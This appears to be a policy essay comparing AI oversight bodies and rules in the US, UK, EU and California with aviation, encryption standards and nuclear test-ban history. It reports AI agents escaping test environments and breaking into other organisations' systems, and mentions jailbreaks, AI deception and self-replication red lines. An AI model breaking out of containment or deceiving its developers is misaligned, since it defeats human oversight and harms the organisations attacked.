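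But the task force has almost reversed the terms that worked in aviation. The FAA promised leniency to airlines that reported their mistakes, and it had clear powers to act against those that didn't fix them. The task force publicly rebuked a company that had come forward, and threatened unspecified consequences that it had no legal power to impose. A company that finds a harmless but embarrassing incident next year might well hesitate to report it. The task force would probably receive more prompt and honest reports if it promised not to punish them, except where someone acted deliberately, than if it issued a stern statement.

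### How Britain's institute compares

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is larger than its American counterpart, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | A very small team | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
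| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |
| Publications | Public reports on AI systems stopped in 2026 | Research papers, free testing software and reports on trends across models |

The money pays for experts and gives them time to study questions that no company has asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. The testers found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system they examined. But experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they needed for another model released six months earlier. This suggests that safeguards can improve quickly when a developer works on them.

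The report mostly did not identify the models behind its results. MITRE's pooled flight data is similar, in that the general pattern matters more than which airline made which mistake. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but a hospital choosing between two models would want to know which one took 40 times as long to break.

More money has not given AISI more authority. Companies give it access to leading models voluntarily, and nearly all the companies whose cooperation it needs are American. The pace of the work has also strained its staff, and several employees are reportedly on sick leave for stress.

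### The request to test in America first

In September 2026, Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported in City AM that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request showed how much AISI depended on Washington. Politico had broken the story the day before, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies.

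Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and said only American organisations could use the model at first. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute still had strong relationships with all the frontier developers.

This was the second such dispute in a few months. Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In June, American officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026).

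The official's explanation makes sense for a model that finds flaws in software, since every additional organisation with access is another place it could leak from. But testing in sequence takes longer, and companies don't want to wait. If American agencies use their full 30 days and AISI then needs another 30, a company that wants both reviews must wait two months. That is longer than the six-week delay Anthropic chose for itself, so a company in a hurry might well skip the second review.

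The White House reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited The Telegraph. The change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The episode confirmed how fragile AISI's access was. Britain had spent three years building what Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world, but it lost early access to an important model at another government's request and needed a minister's persuasion to get it back.

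A treaty could make the institutes' access to models more secure. An easier improvement would be for the British and American institutes to test at the same time, as they did with OpenAI's o1, and share their findings. The British institute would no longer have to wait its turn, and the smaller American centre would get help from a larger team.

### What voluntary testing can and cannot do

Suppose that on day 28 of a 30-day review, government testers discover that a model can take over the control system of a water plant. They warn the company and advise it to delay the release. The company's engineers think they can fix the problem in three weeks, but a rival plans to release its own model the following Tuesday. Under the executive order, the company is still allowed to release the model on schedule. If the government classifies the finding, the company's customers may never learn that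 the testers objected.

Most companies would probably wait in such an extreme case, if only for fear of legal trouble or bad press. Ambiguous cases are harder. For example, the testers may have had too little time to be sure, or may have found a jailbreak that works only one time in fifty. The company then has to judge the risk itself, and it loses money by being careful. Nobody outside can later check whether it judged well, because neither the test nor the result is public.

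Supporters of voluntary terms can point out that these terms have produced working arrangements with five major developers, while Congress has passed no broad AI law. Testers also need engineers at the company who are willing to remove a model's safeguards, explain an odd result and repair a flaw the next day. A company legally required to cooperate may respond through its lawyers and hand over only what the statute lists. A statute would also have to define the tests, and a hacking test that is difficult in January may be too easy by June.

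The best of these arguments concerns the engineers, and aviation gives it some support, since airlines also volunteered their data. But they gave it to an agency that could ground their aircraft, which was a strong reason to cooperate. Supporters of purely voluntary AI testing have adopted the cooperation without that enforcement power. Companies do have some other reasons to take part. WilmerHale expects that parts of the order may be included in government contracts, so a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has good reason to stay on good terms with its testers. This pressure is weaker on a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and an administration can relax it without telling anyone.

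A law could leave most testing voluntary but require developers of frontier models to give a government institute access before release and to report serious incidents. If testers found a danger on a short list set out in the law, an official could delay the release for a limited time, perhaps 30 days, and the company could appeal. A scientific panel could help update the tests, much as the ozone panels informed the limits on CFCs.

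If the testers could delay a model's release, companies might be more guarded with them, since a candid conversation with an engineer could lead to a delay. Aviation reduced this problem by dividing the work among separate organizations. MITRE holds the shared data, the FAA enforces the rules and the safety board investigates accidents. An AI law could similarly leave testing to CAISI or AISI and let a separate regulator decide whether to delay a release. The regulator would see the testers' conclusions but not everything the company had told them.

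## Rules drafted jointly by officials and outside experts

A law that let officials delay a dangerous model would have to define a frontier model, a serious incident and an adequate test. Few legislators could write those definitions alone, so governments have asked outside experts to help draft the text. Officials and outside experts have long worked together this way on encryption. NIST, which houses the American AI testing centre, ran one encryption process that cryptographers still admire and another that ended in scandal.

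### A cipher that anyone could attack

By the late 1990s the US government's standard cipher, DES, was too weak. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another. Many cryptographers had also distrusted DES since the 1970s, because the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, had influenced its design and would not explain how.

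NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through a public competition. It used public comments and an open workshop to settle the criteria before it asked for entries, according to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). Every cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and be free for anyone in the world to use. NIST gave security the most weight, ahead of cost, speed and simplicity.

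Teams from 12 countries entered 15 ciphers. NIST published them all in August 1998 and invited anyone to attack them. Rival teams had the best reason to try. When Deutsche Telekom presented its entry at the first conference, other cryptographers found a weakness almost at once. A year later NIST named five finalists and asked for more attacks. It received 136 sets of comments and put them all online.

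NIST officials still made the decision. They considered scoring the finalists with a formula, but rejected the idea because they thought people would dispute the weights and a scoring system invented without much public discussion would look unfair. Nearly everyone at the last conference wanted a single winner, so NIST picked just one, Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST published the standard in November 2001, and by 2020 its testing programme had validated more than 5,700 products or components that used it.

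The NSA took part in this competition too, testing how the finalists ran on computer chips. But it would have struggled to hide a flaw in a foreign design that the world's best cryptographers were competing to break.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption also needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict the number behind a key doesn't have to break the cipher. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate random numbers, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had supplied.

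Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs *s*Q and uses *s*P to make its next secret. Now suppose that whoever picked the points chose them so that P = *d*Q, and kept *d*. That person can take one output and multiply it by *d*:

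*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

This gives them the next secret, which lets them compute every later "random" number. The real generator outputs only part of each point, but an attacker can guess the missing part in at most 65,536 tries. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe experiments in which they and others replaced the points in several security programs with points whose *d* they knew. A small computing cluster broke the easiest program in about two seconds and most of the others in one to three hours.

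People noticed the danger early. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a member of the drafting committee where Q had come from. The member replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way that would have made a hidden *d* much less likely. The member also mentioned not being allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2006 mathematicians in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was not even properly random. NIST published the standard anyway, without naming the NSA as the source.

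In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept Dual_EC. It advised against using the generator only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It published a standard without Dual_EC in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

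Outsiders found serious flaws in both cases. In the AES competition, a serious flaw counted against an entry under rules everyone knew, but nothing obliged NIST to drop Dual_EC or even to give a good reason for keeping it. NIST also lacked the expertise to judge the NSA's work. Kelsey had written in an internal draft that he had reached the limit of his competence and needed help, including from "the NSA guys".

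*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes an admission by NIST that its staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor in an algorithm, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one. The committee recommended open competitions where suitable, more technical staff, and the ability to reject the NSA's advice. NIST also began requiring its standards to credit all NSA contributions.

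### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Legislators left that to a code of practice, which the European Commission's AI Office would organise.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the work. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including AI developers, academics, publishers and civil rights groups. The chairs wrote each draft and revised it after the participants commented in writing and at meetings.

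| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | Set out broad measures and left many details open; listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Added more specific commitments and indicators for measuring them |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Cut much of the detail; made discrimination and some other risks optional for companies to assess |
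| Final code | July 2025 | Told companies to consider fundamental rights when looking for risks, but kept a shorter list of dangers they must always assess |

AI companies and their trade associations pressed for most of the cuts. They objected especially to compulsory outside testing and to copyright duties that they thought went beyond the Act. The US government also complained to the Commission. On the other side, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when the third draft made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination, and publishers and authors objected to the copyright provisions. The final version included concessions to both sides.

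Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that AI developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could do little more in meetings than submit questions and vote on them online. The workshops had a practical reason, since only the developers could say how a measure would work inside their companies. But readers of the drafts generally could not trace a change to whoever had requested it. This was far easier in the AES competition, where NIST published the comments it received.

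### What a company agrees to when it signs

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks. For each model, it must always examine four dangers: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

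The company itself sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, but there are exceptions, including one for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

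The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, but signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the AI Office another way, which probably means more questions and more legal work. This may be why most of the large developers signed the code even though several of them had criticised it.

### Enforcement and the scientific panel

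The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

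The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some later requests concerned that summer's escapes, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), relying on reporting by Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the agents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

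The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission can point out that developers must notify it while they are still developing one of the most advanced models. If the lawyers are right, only legislators can close the gap, because the code's drafters could only explain how to carry out duties that legislators had already created.

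In June 2026, the Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and all serve for two years in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, chairs the panel. The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks. It can also issue a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. An alert allows the Commission to open an investigation.

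The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents, AI that improves itself, and whether people will still be able to monitor models. The panel is much closer to decisions than the UN's panel is, because the officials it advises can order a company to act on its advice. But the experts joined almost a year after the code was finished, so they can influence only how the AI Office applies it.

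The AI Office needs the outside experts' help. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

### California's first bill and its veto

California's legislature began with a much tougher bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules and someone was hurt.

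The legislature passed the bill over the objections of most large AI companies. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

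Newsom also asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who then ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and has since joined Anthropic. The group released a draft for public comment in March 2025 and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety measures, and others would check whether the disclosures were true.

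### What the experts changed and what bargaining changed

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. On July 9, 2025, three weeks after the experts reported, he added disclosure rules for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

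| The experts' recommendation | What SB 53 requires | Limits and late changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model | Companies may redact trade secrets and security details |
| Let outsiders check companies' claims | Reports describe the role of any outside evaluators | Legislators removed a plan for compulsory yearly audits from 2030 |
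| Protect whistleblowers | Companies may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks | Late amendments limited this largely to staff who work on those risks |
| Report dangerous incidents | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| Keep the law's thresholds up to date | A state department recommends changes every year | The legislature has to adopt them |

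The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains the disclosure rules in more detail. Breaking the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

The disclosure rules appeared in the bill only after the experts had reported, which is good evidence that the experts changed it. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection, so the experts did not invent these ideas. They seem to have helped mostly by giving the governor a version he could accept, built around disclosure instead of liability. He might have signed such a bill without them, although signing it so soon after the veto would have been harder to explain.

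Legislators then removed much of the verification during bargaining. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reports that the last amendments reduced the number of people the bill protected. This matters because a contractor who cleans up test data may well notice a problem before the head of safety does.

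The final bill also reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The experts had been wary of thresholds based on company size, since a small firm can build a powerful model. The revenue threshold protects start-ups from paperwork, a reasonable political aim, but it did not come from the technical advice.

### How SB 53 has worked so far

The law took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report. Nobody had died or been hurt. SB 1047 might have covered the attack because its broader definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this raised the risk of serious harm. Wiener now says that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

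In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The most detailed study of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026). They see the law as a first step that should produce evidence for better laws later. They argue that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. Several of them worked on the 2025 report, so they have some reason to favor the law. Another co-author, who has studied how to sort incident reports, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them.

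Critics doubt that the state can learn much from what companies send it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way of checking compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but warns that the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must send in even when nothing has changed, could turn into box-ticking unless officials analyse them.

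Other states have nevertheless copied the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois, all built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks. Some of that agreement may exist because the drafters had worked together. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and, like Ziosi, a vice-chair for the EU code.

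### Whether joint drafting weakens the rules

Both texts became weaker in places as they neared completion, and companies pressed for much of the weakening. In California, the clearest losses, such as the audits, came in ordinary legislative bargaining after the experts had finished. Companies would have lobbied just as hard against a bill that officials had written alone, so the weakening there is not a good reason for governments to draft AI rules by themselves.

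The practical case for technical help is also strong. An engineer can learn from the AI Act that she must reduce systemic risks, but she needs the code to learn which dangers to test for, what to write down and whom to tell. Without such a code, the AI Office would have to argue with each company about what the Act meant, and a court might decide that the duty was too vague to justify a fine.

Requests to change a draft rule are hardest to judge when they are technically sound and also convenient for whoever makes them. Suppose a draft requires outside experts to test whether each advanced model could help someone make biological weapons. A company replies that only a few teams in the world can do this, and that they are booked for months. This may be true, and if so, an exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is sensible. But a company could also use the exception to avoid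 testing by making little effort to find one. Officials need enough expertise of their own to tell these cases apart. NIST lacked such expertise when the NSA assured it that Dual_EC was safe.

The AES competition is a limited guide to drafting AI rules, because everyone who entered wanted a strong cipher and the losers could use the winner for free. AI developers will bear the compliance costs of the rules they help write, so their position is closer to the NSA's in the Dual_EC case, where a participant had an interest in a weak standard and knew more than the officials in charge. When the AI Office next revises the code, it could easily adopt one protection from the AES competition by publishing each proposed change with the name of whoever asked for it and the chairs' reason for accepting or rejecting it. Companies could still ask for exceptions, but their rivals and critics could point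 out unnecessary ones before the text became final.

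## Collaboration under secrecy and between rival states

NIST could run the AES competition in public because no bank or government was using the ciphers yet. A researcher who learns how to break encryption that banks already use cannot safely publish the method, since thieves would have it before the banks could switch. But if the researcher tells only the government, other experts cannot check the finding or the government's response.

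A different problem arises when the experts work for states that distrust each other. An American scientist and a Chinese one may agree that a model is dangerous, but each government may still suspect the other of trying to slow it down or learn its secrets. Cryptographers faced the problem of secrecy in the 1970s, and nuclear scientists faced distrust between rival states about twenty years earlier.

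### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, most serious American work on codes took place inside the NSA. Then university researchers began to publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without having shared a key beforehand. A year later three researchers at MIT found a practical way to implement it, now called RSA. The NSA had good reason to worry, because its job includes reading foreign messages.

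In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that authors who published cryptography papers might be breaking arms export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman gave talks in place of two of his students because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend in court.

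The NSA also sought a say in grants for cryptography research. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It lifted the order within two months, after his university protested.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, wanted the agency to see papers before publication, and came to think he would need the researchers' agreement. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary scheme. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would answer promptly and explain any objection. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could publish regardless of its conclusion. Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had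 not shown that open research did any harm.

Some authors sent in their papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. Many others never took part, and the scheme faded as the field grew. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose talks Hellman had given, was working at Xerox by 1989, when the agency objected to his paper on fast ciphers. Xerox held the paper back, but a copy had already got out and someone posted it online.

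So the scheme probably stopped very little, but it ended the threats and gave the NSA a way to raise a concern without going to court. Nobody outside the agency can say how much intelligence it lost because of open research. The benefit of that research is easier to see, since RSA went on to protect online shopping and banking for decades.

### The reported request to pause in 2026

In 2026 the sensitive work was going on inside AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private conversations had been going on since the summer.

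The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency. The day before, the NSA had publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

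In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

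They did not mention a pause. VandeHei reported the next day that the administration had asked for one and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly what the agency asked for or whether the companies complied.

Part of this went well, since the companies told the government about a danger and the government warned the public without giving attackers the method. VandeHei writes that the companies' information led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than they had expected, which is unusually clear evidence that researchers changed an official decision.

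The weak point of the 2026 request is that it has no document comparable to the 1981 scheme, which everyone could read and which gave authors a way to dispute the NSA's judgments. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. As with the classified threshold for testing, other experts cannot judge whether officials are stopping the right models.

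### Whether a pause would help

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over when and how to disclose a weakness, but distinguishes this from not looking for weaknesses. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in how people see the field, though cryptographers made the same case long before her company existed.

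Two older cases give some idea of how long a discovery can be kept secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British spy agency GCHQ, invented essentially the same method as RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, and researchers at MIT found it independently four years later. In 1974 an IBM team working on the DES cipher discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. DES already resisted the attack, which explains some of the design choices that had made outsiders suspicious.

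Secrecy gained four years in one case and about sixteen in the other, so it can be useful despite Goldwasser's argument. But Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, and other companies will presumably build models as good as theirs, so secrets of this kind will probably last much less time than they used to.

A pause also delays the warning. Suppose an American company would find a weakness in the encryption banks use in March, and a hostile state would find it in September. If the company finds it and tells the NSA, banks have six months to replace the encryption, but if the company has paused, they get no warning. The case for pausing depends on theft, because a spy who steals the company's method in April leaves the banks only a month. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear such theft by China. Better security would address that fear with fewer drawbacks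 than a pause, but only if the company's security is good enough, which outsiders can't check either.

### The Geneva experts and the test ban

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. Both were testing hydrogen bombs, and radioactive fallout was turning up in milk. Both governments saw advantages in a test ban, but President Eisenhower would not accept one unless the United States could detect cheating. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to let scientists study whether detection was possible.

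The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat opposite scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect from the sound and the radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because the debris mostly stays in the ground and the shaking resembles that of an earthquake.

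Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. A clear pull at even one station means an earthquake. When the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement, and seismologists need more stations to be sure of detecting it.

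The Americans first wanted about 650 stations, and the Soviet side about 110. A British compromise produced a plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts measured explosions in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb was about 15. They reached three main conclusions:

- The network would have a good chance of detecting tests in the lower atmosphere down to one kiloton.
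- It would correctly identify about 90% of earthquakes on land that shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton explosion.
- Between 20 and 100 events a year of about that size would remain ambiguous, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests and negotiate a treaty. By early November the Americans, British and Soviets had stopped testing, and none resumed until September 1961.

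The figures for underground tests had to be revised in less than five months. The experts had based them on a single explosion, Rainier, which the Americans set off under Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the Americans set off several more, and the signals were weaker than expected from Rainier. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the network could distinguish explosions from earthquakes only down to about 20 kilotons.

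Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt cavern, the signal was about 70 times weaker, enough to make a five-kiloton bomb look like 70 tons of explosive. Soviet scientists suspected that the Americans were looking for excuses to avoid a ban. Some American weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, did oppose one, but the new data was sound.

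Negotiators now had to make up for a weaker network with more inspections, and they could not agree on how many. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. That summer they gave up on banning underground tests. In less than two weeks in Moscow, they agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Fallout dropped sharply, but the two countries went on to set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions underground.

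Public anger about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis might have produced the 1963 treaty without the Geneva conference. The conference's effect on Eisenhower's offer is much clearer. The experts were wrong to give governments such a firm figure based on one explosion. If they had said the limit might be anywhere from 5 to 20 kilotons, the new data would have looked less like a retreat.

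### What Pugwash contributed

Scientists from the two blocs also met privately. In July 1957, 22 of them gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash Conferences have continued since. Participants come as individuals and talk in private, so a physicist can try out an idea without committing a government to it.

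Soviet participants needed official permission to attend and reported back afterwards. Western ideas reached the Kremlin through those reports, though the meetings may also have served Soviet propaganda, as a US Senate subcommittee concluded in 1961.

At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in both countries to reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and offered to allow three of these "black boxes" on Soviet soil. The two sides still disagreed about inspections, so they did not agree to ban underground tests.

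The same letter showed the risk of informal talks. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet official that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only numbers between eight and ten.

Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that private contacts between scientists also helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences in a 1972 treaty. Many Soviet officials had at first found it absurd to object to a defensive weapon. The argument is plausible, though missile defences were also expensive and didn't work very well, which would have made them easier to give up. Khrushchev's letter is better evidence of influence than the Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat received in 1995.

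### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have led the dialogues. The group first met in England in October 2023 and had met again in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai by July 2025.

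In Beijing the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not deceive its developers about whether it could do these things. In Venice they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai they warned that AI systems were showing signs of deception and called for red lines that countries could verify.

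It is useful that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on all this, because a common objection to AI rules is that China would never take the risks seriously. But no government is known to have taken up any of their proposals in an official letter like Khrushchev's. The participants are also further from the technology than the early Pugwash members, several of whom had helped to build the bomb. Most signers of the AI statements are academics, while companies build the frontier models. An engineer at a Chinese company who knew how hard it is to contain an AI agent might add more than another famous professor, if the company allowed it.

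### Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI risks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed in 2025. China's account of Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea that October merely listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate.

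The escapes of the summer of 2026 seem to have made the subject more urgent. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

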